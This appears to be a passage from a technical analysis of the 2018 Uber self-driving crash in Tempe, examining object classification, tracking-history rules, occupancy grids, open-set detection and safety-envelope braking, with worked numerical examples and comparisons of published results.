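Developers can account for this difference by choosing the label with the lowest expected loss instead of the highest score. In the earlier example, the shares were 0.35 for pedestrian and 0.53 for bicycle. Suppose treating a pedestrian as a bicycle has a loss of 10 and the opposite error has a loss of 1. The expected loss is then 3.5 for the label "bicycle" and 0.53 for "pedestrian", so the system should choose "pedestrian" despite its lower score. This calculation leaves out the vehicle class, for which both labels would be wrong.

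However, a system in doubt cannot always err on the safe side. Mori and colleagues looked for legal categories where it could make a conservative assumption, and accepted only two. Most other confusions led directly to a breach of the traffic rules. They derived their categories by argument from one country's law, and acknowledge that they still need to validate how useful the categories are for driving.

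### What tests have measured

There are few direct measurements of how detectors handle people pushing bicycles, partly because of how datasets are labelled. Cityscapes includes these people in its "person" class, so a published score for the whole class does not show how well a network recognises them.

The closest published comparison is between people on foot and people on bicycles or other devices. Cordts and colleagues tested several networks on Cityscapes, and the best one scored an intersection over union of 93.3 percent for cars, 78.9 for persons, 66.0 for bicycles and 55.0 for riders. The low score for riders is consistent with the idea that a person combined with a bicycle is harder to recognise than a person alone. But the rider class also includes wheelchair users and skateboarders, and the dataset may contain fewer riders to learn from. The networks date from 2016, so the gap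 between classes is more informative today than the scores.

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) reports an audit in which leading pedestrian detectors performed clearly worse on children than on adults. This supports the claim that detectors do worse on less typical pedestrians, but the audit measured whether the software detected people, not how long it took to classify them. The paper also attributes the Uber crash to a "low-confidence detection" of a pedestrian. The NTSB's timeline does not support this, as it gives no confidence figures.

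Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance cameras and software, tested its software on the police video of the crash. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, described the test eight days after the crash in *When It Comes to AV Safety, Experience Counts* (Shashua, 2018). The company played the video on a TV monitor, filmed the screen and ran the software on that recording. According to Shashua, the software clearly detected Herzberg about one second before impact and drew boxes on both her and the bicycle. A separate module marked a road user in the space ahead. A third module used the apparent motion in the images to check that the object was three-dimensional, but its confidence was low. Shashua attributed the low confidence to the poor images and the lack of information that a production car would have.

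The test suggests that software of the time could detect the outline, even in a degraded copy of a dark video. However, the test used only one clip, and the company knew what was in it. Shashua did not report how often the same settings produced false detections. BloombergQuint's *The Autonomous-Car Company That’s Selling Safety First* (2018) states that the software correctly identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, but Shashua's own article mentions only detections and boxes. BloombergQuint also notes that Shashua had made safety central to Mobileye's marketing.

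Mobileye's detection, one second before impact, would have come about a second too late to prevent the collision by braking alone. Uber's system had already labelled the object a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact. Working from much poorer data, Mobileye's software was better at separating the person from the bicycle but detected them later.

Radar could in principle distinguish walkers from cyclists by their leg movements. Swinging legs add small frequency shifts, known as micro-Doppler, to the reflected signal. But radar measures movement towards or away from the sensor, and Herzberg was walking across the car's path, so most of her leg movement was in a direction that radar measures poorly.

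### Remedies in the data and the class list

The simplest remedy is to collect more examples of the shapes that a classifier gets wrong. Shashua argues that new companies cannot skip the years that established suppliers have spent finding and fixing hundreds of unusual cases and annotating tens of millions of miles of driving. This argument benefits his company, but it is consistent with how training works. Developers can also give rare examples more weight. If the single person pushing a bicycle in the example above counted 50 times, that person's contribution to the error would rise to about 52 and exceed the 25.6 from all the ordinary pedestrians. However, the network might then start to label cyclists as pedestrians.

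Developers could also use finer classes. The self-driving company Argo AI, which has since closed, wrote guidelines with the League of American Bicyclists. Automotive Testing Technology International reports that the first guideline was to treat cyclists as a distinct class and label a diverse set of bicycle images. This helps the software predict how cyclists will behave. It could also make errors about people pushing bicycles more serious, because a sharper distinction between the two classes makes the predicted path change more whenever the label changes.

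Bagwell and colleagues' software does not have to choose between the pedestrian and the object. It gives each its own box and the pair a third, and passes all three to the prediction and planning steps. They define a "pedestrian object" as something attached to a person that changes the person's outline and whose movement the person controls. A suitcase or an umbrella qualifies, but a dog on a lead does not, because it controls its own movement. The software can also use a different motion model for the object because, for example, a person with a stroller cannot easily climb a kerb.

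In one version, the software increases a score each time it detects the object near the pedestrian, and links the two only when the score reaches a threshold. This prevents a single bad frame from creating a false pair, but it delays the link. The pedestrian keeps a separate box until then, so this delay should do less harm than a delay in recognising the person.

Developers can also train software to locate the body's joints. Waymo's *Utilizing key point and pose estimation* (2022) points out that key points such as the nose, knees and ankles show whether a pedestrian is standing or sitting, which a bounding box does not. They can also indicate whether someone intends to cross. For a person pushing a bicycle, they could show that both feet are on the ground. The Waymo Open Dataset has 14 key points per person, with two-dimensional labels for 200,000 views of people but three-dimensional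 labels for only 10,000. At 50 metres, the lidar assumed earlier would return about 14 points from the whole body, roughly one per key point, so the method would rely on the cameras.

Vision-language models can recognise objects and people outside a fixed list of classes. Developers train them on images paired with text, so the models can match an image to a description such as "a person pushing a bicycle" even if no class has that name. Waymo's 2025 account of its system describes such a model for rare and complicated scenes. But these models take longer to run than a small classifier and generally depend on camera images, which in Tempe showed the pedestrian only in the last two seconds or so. There also appear to be no published measurements of how quickly these models recognise a person pushing a bicycle in such conditions.

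### Whether the list of odd shapes ever ends

The main objection to these remedies is that people can push, carry or wear almost anything, so developers will always miss some shapes. The Zoox application, for example, is meant to cover pedestrians who have objects with them, and it lists strollers, suitcases, umbrellas, large boxes, carried children, motorcycles, carts and wheelchairs. It does not list a pushed bicycle, although its definition would cover one and its inventors say the list is not exhaustive.

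Supporters of better classification can reply that the software only has to determine what behaviour an object requires, so it does not need a class for every shape. Mori and colleagues make this point about their legal categories, which apply to any object a vehicle meets, including those that researchers usually set aside as too rare to classify. A person pushing a bicycle, a shopping trolley or a wardrobe on wheels is a pedestrian. The network then has to find the person in the outline and can treat the rest as something the person is moving.

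The reply is convincing for pushed bicycles, which are common on city streets. If Uber's training data contained too few of them, its developers could have found more. The reply is weaker when the person is also hard to recognise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) analyses a crash in which a car in the next lane hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise robotaxi then struck and dragged her. The robotaxi had tracked her up to the first collision, but then acted as if she were no longer there. Its body hid much of her from the lidar during the second impact. Developers are unlikely to collect many examples of people in that position.

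Better training data can reduce the number of shapes a classifier gets wrong, but developers cannot list in advance the ones that remain. The software still needs a rule for objects it cannot classify.

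## The view that the rules for tracking and path prediction failed

Uber's system had rules for objects that it could not classify or whose class kept changing. Some accounts of the Tempe crash blame these rules more than the classifier. On this view, the ADS could have coped with a wrong class if its developers had not made tracking and path prediction depend so heavily on the class.

This view predates the NTSB's timeline. In May 2018, *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn’t Prevent the Deadly Arizona Pedestrian Crash* (Meyer, 2018) relayed a report that Uber blamed the software that decides whether to avoid an object. When the NTSB released its investigation files in November 2019, IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* found "a cascade of poor design decisions" in them.

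This view relies on the position data, because Herzberg's position did not depend on how the software classified her. An object that has moved a metre to the right in the last 0.7 seconds will probably keep moving right, whether it is a pedestrian, a bicycle or unidentified. Extending that movement in a straight line would have given much the same warning whichever classification the software chose.

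### How the class decided the predicted path

When Uber's software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions and based the predicted path on the typical goal for the new class.

The ADS first lost Herzberg's tracking history when the lidar took over from the radar. The radar had estimated her speed 5.6 seconds before impact, but when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the ADS could not determine her velocity. The software prioritized some sensors' tracks over others, partly by how recent the observation was. The lost radar estimate may not have been very useful, since she was walking across the beam.

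Developers can have a good reason to discard an object's history when its label changes. The new label may mean that the tracker has jumped from one object to another, such as from a parked car to a person stepping out from behind it, so the old positions belong to the wrong object. The NTSB does not give Uber's reason. In Tempe, though, the pedestrian moved less than 20 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so a simple distance check could probably have shown that the relabelled object was the same one.

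The ADS assigned no goal to objects in the class "other". It predicted that they would stay where they were and ignored them unless they were already directly in the car's path. The NTSB explains that the system could not infer where these objects were likely to go because it had not identified them. But software can measure an object's movement without knowing its class. The ADS applied the rule for "other" objects from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, while the pedestrian was crossing the space where the left-turn lanes form.

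The ADS generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a travel lane would follow that lane. The NTSB's description of this rule doesn't quite match its timeline. In the description, an object newly reclassified as a bicycle can be assigned the goal of following its lane immediately, without any tracking history. In the timeline, the ADS first predicted that the new "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds before impact and the new "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds would stay still, and a moment later predicted that each would follow the lane. In neither case did it predict that the pedestrian would cross the road.

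The ADS then kept the "bicycle" label until 1.5 seconds before impact. The timeline's data points seem to be about 0.1 seconds apart, so the ADS should have collected roughly ten positions under one class while Herzberg walked more than a metre sideways. It still predicted that she would continue along the left through lane. The loss of her earlier tracking history cannot explain this prediction, because the software had a new history by then. The goal seems to have outweighed that new history, although the NTSB cautions that path prediction drew on many factors that its table leaves out.

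The ADS also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict a crossing only from their measured velocity. This made them especially dependent on tracking history, which the ADS erased when an object's classification changed, so labeling Herzberg a pedestrian for a single reading would not have helped her.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that the ADS did not correctly predict her goal, either as a jaywalking pedestrian or as a cyclist. If she had been riding across the road at the same place, the ADS could have classified her correctly and still predicted the wrong path.

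### A crossing with and without the history

An example shows how much the erased history can matter. A person walks across a road from the left at 1.4 m/s and will reach the centre of a lane at the same moment as a car travelling at a steady 20 m/s, or about 45 mph. The lane is 4.1 metres wide, like the through lanes on Mill Avenue, so its edge is 2.05 metres from its centre. The software detects the person 5.6 seconds before impact and measures their position every 0.1 seconds, with a typical error of 10 centimetres.

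Two measurements are not enough to estimate the speed. The person moves only 14 centimetres between them, and the position errors alone produce a typical speed error of 1.4 m/s, as large as the speed itself. If the software fits a straight line through n positions, the typical speed error is

σᵥ = σ / (Δt × √(n(n² − 1) / 12)),

where σ is the position error and Δt is the time between measurements. With seven positions, the error falls to 0.19 m/s. Over the next five seconds, that adds up to an error of about one metre in where the person will be, which is small enough to show that they will probably be in the lane.

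Suppose the software needs seven positions in a row to predict any movement, and treats the object as stationary until it has them. One version keeps every position, while the other erases them whenever the object's class changes, which in this example is every 0.4 seconds.

| Time to impact | Distance from lane centre | History kept | History erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 7.8 m | 1 position; no conflict | 1 position; no conflict |
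| 5.2 s | 7.3 m | 5 positions; no conflict | 1 position; no conflict |
| 5.0 s | 7.0 m | 7 positions; conflict | 3 positions; no conflict |
| 3.0 s | 4.2 m | 27 positions; conflict | 3 positions; no conflict |
| 1.5 s | 2.1 m | 42 positions; conflict | 2 positions; no conflict |
| 1.4 s | 2.0 m | 43 positions; conflict | 3 positions; conflict, because the person is in the lane |

The version that keeps the history predicts a conflict 5.0 seconds before impact, when the car is 100 metres away. The other version never has more than four positions, so it predicts a conflict only once the person is in the lane, 1.4 seconds and 28 metres before impact. Both use the same classifier with the same mistakes, so the 3.6-second difference comes entirely from the rule on keeping the history.

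Herzberg probably walked faster than this. The NTSB's *Crash Summary Report* (2019) states that the front right side of the Volvo struck her in the right through lane. That location, the lane widths and her position at first detection suggest that she averaged about 1.7 m/s. Visual Expert's *Death By Uber Part 2*, a critique of the police investigation, assumes about 1.9 m/s.

Her label also changed less regularly than in the example. It stayed at "other" for a second and later at "bicycle" for 1.1 seconds, and both periods are long enough to record seven positions. If the software had erased her history at every recorded change but otherwise predicted straight-line movement for every class, it would have predicted a conflict 4.6 seconds before impact, lost that prediction at 4.2 seconds, when her label changed, and regained it at about 2.0 seconds.

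IEEE Spectrum attributed the car's failure to slow down to the repeated loss of the pedestrian's tracking history. The example suggests that this loss alone was not enough to cause the failure. The ADS also treated "other" objects as static and expected bicycles to follow their lane, and these rules suppressed the warning during the two periods when the label was steady.

This result depends on the assumed measurement error. At 100 metres, a lidar may return only a few points from a person, so the measured position could easily be off by 20 centimetres. The software would then need eleven positions to reach the same accuracy, but it would have only ten from the period when it classified the person as "other".

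### Carrying an uncertain class over time

A tracker can keep an object's history and still take a new label into account. It stores the positions in one track and attaches a probability for each class, which it updates with every reading. In the simplest version, it multiplies each class's old probability by the classifier's new score and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P_new(c) = P_old(c) × s(c) / Σₖ [P_old(k) × s(k)].

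Here s(c) is the new score for class c, and the sum runs over all the classes k.

Taken one reading at a time, the invented scores used earlier to illustrate classification delay changed the label four times, and the label stayed correct after 2.0 seconds. If the tracker instead starts with equal probabilities and multiplies the scores, the label changes only twice, from vehicle to bicycle and then to pedestrian. But pedestrian becomes the most probable class only after 2.5 seconds, because the earlier "bicycle" readings still count.

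So making the label steadier can also delay it. The benefit comes from giving the prediction software the probabilities instead of only the label. At 2.0 seconds, the probabilities are 49 percent for pedestrian and 51 percent for bicycle. Suppose the software gives a pedestrian a 90 percent chance of entering the car's lane and a bicycle a 20 percent chance. Using both probabilities, it would calculate the risk as 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.51 × 0.2, or about 54 percent, instead of the 20 percent it would calculate from the label "bicycle" alone.

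Multiplying the scores treats each reading as independent evidence, but a classifier that mistakes a person pushing a bicycle for something else will often make the same mistake a tenth of a second later. The tracker can then assign a very high probability to the wrong class. Keeping the positions helps even in this case, if the prediction software uses them.

Autoware runs pedestrian and bicycle motion models side by side, so it already keeps a track when the label switches between the two. But by default its tracker does not pass on the velocity of unknown objects, so later steps may have to treat them much as Uber's ADS treated objects labeled "other".

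Some developers now train the tracker instead of writing its rules by hand, as Sun described at Motional in 2025. A trained tracker does not need a written rule for deleting an object's history when its label changes. Its developers would still have to test whether label changes disturb its velocity estimates.

### Uber's changes and its re-simulation

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it had changed the two rules that most affected pedestrians. The ADS now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed and used them, together with the class, to predict its path. It could also assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk.

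The NTSB asked Uber how its changes might have affected the Tempe crash. Uber's self-driving unit ran a simulation with a September 2018 version of its software and reported that the new version would have correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at a distance of about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. Uber said the new version would also have predicted that she would cross into the car's path, started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash.

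The reported classification came 1.1 seconds after the radar first detected her in the actual crash. That would be a short classification delay if the label then held, but the NTSB did not specify in its summary of the result whether it did.

Fortune (2019) rightly presented the result as something Uber had told the NTSB. The company had an interest in showing that it had fixed the problem, and its engineers knew which crash the software had to handle. The NTSB describes no independent check of the result. It cited the simulation in its analysis only to support the conclusion that some of the changes could have affected the outcome.

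The simulation also cannot show which change made the difference. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says the September version contained the new prediction rules, new emergency-braking behaviour and "other changes", which the report does not list. Uber had planned some changes before the crash. It had also altered how the system combined data from its sensors, which could have affected the object's classification as well as its predicted path.

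The simulation is particularly hard to interpret because the new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian early on. It therefore did not show how the software's prediction rules would have handled several more seconds of wrong labels. Supporters of the view that the classifier failed can point out that the simulated car avoided the crash once the label was right, but the software also had a new rule for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

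The two NTSB documents describe the simulation's input differently. The *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation of the sensor data from the crash, while the final report describes one of the circumstances, including the surroundings and the pedestrian's known positions. If Uber replayed the original sensor data, the new classifier had to process the real returns from Herzberg and her bicycle. The result depends on how realistically Uber modelled them if it built a virtual scene, and it may reveal little about whether the classifier could recognise their outline.

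Later road tests provided little further evidence about the new rules. At the time of the NTSB's final report, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

### Her outline or her location

These rules explain why the ADS predicted the wrong path, but not why it never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. The NTSB's explanations for the missing label are hard to reconcile. The NTSB blames the design's failure to consider jaywalking pedestrians, yet it also states that the system could identify pedestrians away from a crosswalk. In its analysis, it also suggests that identifying objects is difficult for any ADS.

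Journalists and other readers understood the jaywalking explanation in several ways. According to IEEE Spectrum, the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. McCausland (2019), in *Uber self-driving car in fatal crash did not recognize that pedestrians jaywalk*, quoted an NTSB document that describes the same limitation. *Uber's Self-Driving Car Didn't Know Pedestrians Could Jaywalk* also says that Uber had not programmed its car to look for pedestrians away from crosswalks.

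Other readers thought the list of classes was incomplete. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list, in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, saw the problem as a missing object class for jaywalking pedestrians. The Hill's *Self-driving car that killed woman couldn't tell she was jaywalking* reported that Uber had since added jaywalkers to the objects its system recognised. But the NTSB's technical documents describe the change as a new goal for pedestrians, not a new class.

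*Blind Spot*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a third interpretation, that the model used a nearby crosswalk as a feature when classifying pedestrians. The Associated Press (2019) discussed only prediction, reporting that the car could not anticipate what jaywalkers would do.

The Associated Press's wording fits the technical descriptions best. If the ADS could never classify someone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian, Uber would not have needed a rule for predicting the paths of pedestrians there. The total restriction that IEEE Spectrum described is therefore unlikely, although the document McCausland quoted supports it.

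The interpretation in *Blind Spot* is harder to rule out. A classifier that used distance to a crosswalk as one feature among many could still recognise most people away from crosswalks, but with lower scores. Herzberg's location might then have lowered her score for "pedestrian", and the bicycle might have lowered it further. *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, a commentary on the preliminary report, blamed the perception system. The commentator had suggested soon after the crash that the software might have misclassified her as a bicycle. The later timeline confirmed that the software had classified her that way, but did not establish why.

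Uber could have separated the effects of outline and location by running the March 2018 software on the four combinations of a person with or without a bicycle, at a crosswalk or away from one. The walking speed, distance and lighting would have to stay the same. Three of the results would be informative:

| Test | If only the outline mattered | If only the location mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone, away from a crosswalk | Pedestrian | Not a pedestrian |
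| Person pushing a bicycle, at a crosswalk | Not a pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| Person alone, at a crosswalk | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |

If the software recognised the person in all three tests but not when they pushed a bicycle where there was no crosswalk, only the combination of outline and location would have prevented the correct label. Uber could also have tested the effect of location without new recordings. The ADS relied on a detailed map that included road markings, so engineers could have added a crosswalk at the crash site and replayed the original sensor data. If the label had changed to "pedestrian", the location would have been at least part of the reason for the original misclassification.

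To test the prediction rules, engineers would need a different replay that keeps the labels the ADS recorded. They could first restore only the tracking history, then also let the system predict movement for objects labeled "other", and finally let measured movement override the lane-following goal. For comparison, they could keep the old rules and fix the label at "pedestrian" from the first lidar detection. Based on the NTSB's description of the rules, this version should have predicted a crossing once it had measured the pedestrian's velocity. If the replay with the new rules and the recorded labels also predicted the collision in time, correcting either the class or the rules would have been enough to predict it.

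## The view that braking should not wait for a class

A better classifier or better prediction rules could have given Uber's vehicle an earlier warning in Tempe, but class-agnostic braking would depend on neither. A car must not hit a person, a fallen tree or a sofa, so on this view it should brake for anything solid that is in its path or about to enter it, and identify the object afterwards.

Human drivers often react to an object before they know what it is. In *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Wong, Wang and colleagues describe a driver who noticed a small black creature ahead, too far away to recognise, and changed lanes to avoid it. The driver learned only afterwards that it was a raccoon. The researchers argue that a system trained to find only known classes is not good enough for real roads. They worked at Uber's own self-driving unit, and their paper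 came out a month before the NTSB adopted its final report on the crash.

The ADS in Tempe already reacted to objects it classified as "other", but only if they were directly in the car's path. Herzberg was not partly in that path until 1.5 seconds before impact, so a rule that waits for an object to enter the path would have helped little. A more useful rule would need to detect unidentified objects reliably and estimate where they are heading.

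### Occupied and free space

An occupancy grid divides the area around the vehicle into cells and stores, for each cell, the probability that something occupies it. A laser pulse that comes back from 30 metres away is evidence that the cell at 30 metres is occupied and that the cells in front of it are free. As *A Random Finite Set Approach for Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps* (2016) explains, a classic grid combines successive measurements with a Bayesian filter. For each cell, the filter calculates

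new odds = old odds × P(reading | occupied) / P(reading | free).

Suppose a return from a cell is four times as likely if the cell is occupied as if it is free. If the cell starts with a 0.5 probability of being occupied, or odds of 1, three returns raise the odds to 64, a probability of 0.98. At ten sweeps a second this takes 0.3 seconds, and the calculation doesn't use the object's class.

Some grids store the evidence for "free" and for "occupied" separately. In *Environment Perception Framework Fusing Multi-Object Tracking, Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps* (2018), each cell has a value M_F for free and M_O for occupied, and the probability of occupancy is 0.5 × M_O + 0.5 × (1 − M_F). The probability is 0.5 when both values are close to zero because no sensor has reached the cell, and also when both are 0.4 because the readings contradict each other. The separate values let the planner distinguish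 an unseen cell from one with conflicting readings.

Classic grids assume that everything stands still, while dynamic grids also estimate velocity. *Active Velocity Estimation using Light Curtains via Self-Supervised Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) describes a version in which each cell holds a set of weighted particles, each a guess at the velocity of whatever is in the cell. The software moves every particle to where its velocity would take it, then compares the result with new measurements. Particles that land where the sensors register something gain weight, and those that land in free space lose it. After several rounds, the heavy particles indicate the object's speed and direction.

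A label change cannot erase this velocity estimate, because the grid does not use labels. The estimate is less reliable at long range. A person walking at 1.7 m/s, roughly Herzberg's speed, crosses a cell 0.4 metres wide in about a quarter of a second, or two or three lidar sweeps. At 100 metres, a sweep may put only three or four points on the whole body, so some of these cells would get almost no evidence before the person left them.

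### How well networks predict occupancy

Developers now also train neural networks to predict occupancy in three dimensions, often from cameras alone. In a common benchmark, Occ3D-nuScenes, the grid extends 40 metres ahead of the car, behind it and to each side, and is made up of cubes with 0.4-metre sides (*CGOcc*, 2026). Each cube is labelled either as free or as one of 17 classes.

The mean intersection over union on this benchmark averages a network's scores for the 17 classes, so a cube in the right place with the wrong label counts as an error. The class-agnostic score merges all 17 classes into "occupied". Most comparisons rank networks by mean intersection over union, although the class-agnostic score is more relevant to braking that doesn't wait for a class.

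*FDR-Occ* (2026) reports a mean score of 41.2 percent from a single moment's images and 42.2 percent with one earlier frame added, the best in its comparison. On a similar benchmark built from Waymo's data it scores 31.25 percent, while a rival network, ALOcc-3D, scores 30.03. The rival's scores for individual classes differ widely:

| Class | Intersection over union |
|---|---|
| Road | 78.4% |
| Vehicle | 39.6% |
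| Pedestrian | 24.1% |
| Bicyclist | 20.6% |
| Bicycle | 12.2% |
| General objects | 6.5% |

"General objects" are those without a class of their own, so this score seems the most relevant to an unidentified object in the road. It does not mean that the network missed 93 percent of them, because the network would score zero for any cube that it correctly marks as occupied but labels "vehicle". A braking system that ignores class would still stop in that case.

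A network could miss every pedestrian and lose very little of its class-agnostic score, because road surfaces, buildings and plants fill far more cubes than people do. The benchmark's "others" category includes the objects that matter most here, but *LetOccVote* (2026) notes that it is poorly defined and that some methods exclude it from their average.

The benchmark also extends only 40 metres from the car, a distance covered in two seconds at 45 mph, and its official scores count only cubes that the cameras can see. In Tempe the cameras did not show the pedestrian until about two seconds before impact. A network with a perfect score on Occ3D-nuScenes might therefore have warned no earlier than Uber's lidar did.

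Lidar-based networks are closer to the Tempe conditions. *UnO* (2024) describes one that learns without class labels to predict which space is occupied now and which will be occupied in the next few moments. In a test on labelled objects in the Argoverse 2 dataset, it recognised more of the space inside the objects' boxes as occupied than earlier methods did for almost every class, with large gains for strollers, bicyclists and motorcyclists. This is good evidence that a network can detect rare road users without being trained on their classes. However, the test measured only recall, the share of truly occupied space that the network found. It did not penalise marking empty road as occupied, an error that would make a car brake unnecessarily.

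### Finding objects outside the class list

Occupancy methods treat every object alike. Open-set detection keeps the usual classes but can also recognise that an object belongs to none of them, and it still outlines that object separately.

In the method that Wong and colleagues developed at Uber, a network receives five successive lidar sweeps, viewed from above. One part of the network looks for known objects. Another gives every laser point an embedding, a list of numbers that training makes similar for points on the same object. The network also calculates a typical embedding, or prototype, for each known object it has found and for background such as the road. It then scores how well each point fits each prototype:

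score = −‖φ − μ‖² / (2σ²) − (F/2) × log σ².

Here φ is the point's embedding, μ and σ² are the centre and spread of the prototype, and F is the number of values in an embedding. The network also learns one fixed score for belonging to no prototype, and if that score is the highest, the point is unknown. A standard clustering method then groups unknown points that are close in both space and embedding, and each group becomes an unknown object.

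The researchers tested this on recordings in which the only known classes were vehicle, pedestrian, motorbike and road. The method found 71.3 percent of the 10,127 unknown objects in the test set. On a second set of 289 rare objects, including forklifts, tractors and horses, it found 66.5 percent. In one example it outlined a construction vehicle correctly but labelled it as unknown, a mistake that would not affect braking.

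About three in ten objects were still missed. An object counted as missed unless the predicted outline had an intersection over union above 0.5 with the true one, which is strict because a car could reasonably brake for an object that it had outlined less accurately. More seriously, the researchers did not measure false detections. Their annotators had labelled only objects that someone could remove from the scene, so the researchers could not tell whether an extra detection was an error or a real but unlabelled object.

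Mohan, Hindel and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning*, criticise the Uber method for relying on clustering, which makes it hard to separate new objects from background noise. Their own network estimates how much evidence it has for each class. With K classes and evidence eₖ for class k, a standard measure of uncertainty in this kind of network is

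u = K / Σₖ (eₖ + 1).

The uncertainty u is 1 when there is no evidence for any class. The software treats a small region of space as unknown if its uncertainty is at least three standard deviations above the average, then groups such regions into objects.

This measure may not help with a person pushing a bicycle, because open-set detection is designed for objects that resemble nothing in the training data, and this person resembles two known classes. In an invented example with three classes, an ordinary pedestrian produces evidence of 27 for "pedestrian" and none for the others, so u = 3/30 = 0.1. A person pushing a bicycle might produce 12 for "pedestrian" and 15 for "bicycle", which gives the same total and the same u. The network would treat this person as a known object, even though the evidence does not clearly favor either class.

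The published results come from different tests:

| Method | Dataset | Objects that counted as unknown | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2019 | TOR4D | Anything except vehicles, pedestrians, motorbikes and road | 71.3% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2019 | Rare4D | 289 rare objects | 66.5% |
| Mohan and colleagues, 2025 | KITTI-360 | Classes kept apart from the unknown objects used in training | 45.3% |
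| Mohan and colleagues, 2025 | nuScenes | Mainly buses, construction vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles | 30.6% |

Mohan and colleagues made sure that the unknown objects in the two 2025 tests differed in kind from those the network was trained on, so the lower figures do not mean that the methods got worse. On a combined measure of finding and outlining unknown objects in KITTI-360, their network scored 15.1 percent when it used the Uber team's way of identifying unknown points, compared with 35.3 percent for their full method.

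They also tested two networks that learned an extra class for unknown objects from examples. On nuScenes, these found fewer than 5 percent of the new kinds of object. An "other" class learned from examples is therefore a poor safeguard. The best method in this test still missed more than two-thirds of the unknown objects, so a braking system could not rely on it alone.

### Safety envelopes

A safety envelope is a rule about how much room a vehicle must keep, given its speed and how quickly it can stop. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed at Mobileye. For a car driving behind another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

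d_min = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)).

The rear car travels at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. During the response time ρ, the rear car accelerates at no more than a_acc. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_max. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

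Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a possible acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 6 m/s². If the object ahead has no speed along the road, the required distance is 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 = 47 metres. If the object is a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s², the last term subtracts 25 metres and leaves 22. The formula uses the object's speed, whatever its label. A system that assumed a crossing pedestrian was moving along with the traffic would therefore leave 25 metres too little distance.

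RSS has a similar rule for sideways distance and requires a response only when both distances are too short. For pedestrians, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a response time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s². With these values, a person walking towards the car's path at 1.4 m/s might cover another 2.4 metres before stopping. If the car is 2 metres wide and the two are on course to collide, the sideways distance becomes too short about 2.4 seconds before impact. The distance along the road falls below 47 metres at almost the same time. The car would begin to brake half a second later, with about 37 metres left, and would need 33 metres to stop.

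This simplified example needs position and speed but no label. Other parts of the model do use classes. The pedestrian values above differ from those for cars, and the software must also decide which route a person is following and who has priority. On a road with a sidewalk, for instance, the software may assume under the model that people on the sidewalk will not suddenly run into the road. But once someone has entered the road at a safe distance, the car must brake even if it has priority.

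The values also determine how cautious the car is. If the car assumed that the vehicle ahead could stop instantly, it would have to treat every moving car as a stationary obstacle, and normal traffic would be impossible. For this reason, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof that cars following the longitudinal rule do not collide, and converts the verified model into code that keeps this guarantee. The proof is much stronger evidence than a simulation, but it covers only the rule and the assumed motion of the cars. If the sensors miss an object or measure its speed wrongly, the rule receives incorrect inputs.

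### A second system that brakes on its own

An independent system can also protect people when the main one fails. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend that at least two independent subsystems be able to detect any object. The Tempe vehicle had a second system, Volvo's AEB, but it was off whenever Uber's ADS was driving.

Volvo later simulated what its system would have done in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle, each with a straight path and a constant speed. The system detected that she was on a collision course when the car was 50 metres away. It warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake 1.4 seconds before it. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph, according to the NTSB, compared with 39 mph in the actual crash.

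The simulation assumed that ideal sensors would detect a person pushing a bicycle at night and that the system would recognise her as a hazard, so it does not test whether Volvo's software could recognise the shape. Two of its numbers also fit poorly with the system's stated limits. The AEB was meant to work for pedestrians at up to 43 mph, but 1.4 seconds before impact the car was still going slightly faster. An impact at under 10 mph would also mean that the system had reduced the speed by more than 33 mph, although its stated maximum for pedestrians was 28 mph. Either the stated limits were conservative or the simulation overestimated the system's performance.

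Volvo's AEB also relied on classification. It was built to detect vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and large animals, so it would have acted as a second classifier that could also make errors. In the simulation, it began braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's ADS recognised the emergency in the real crash. Most of its advantage came from braking immediately, whereas the ADS delayed braking for one second.

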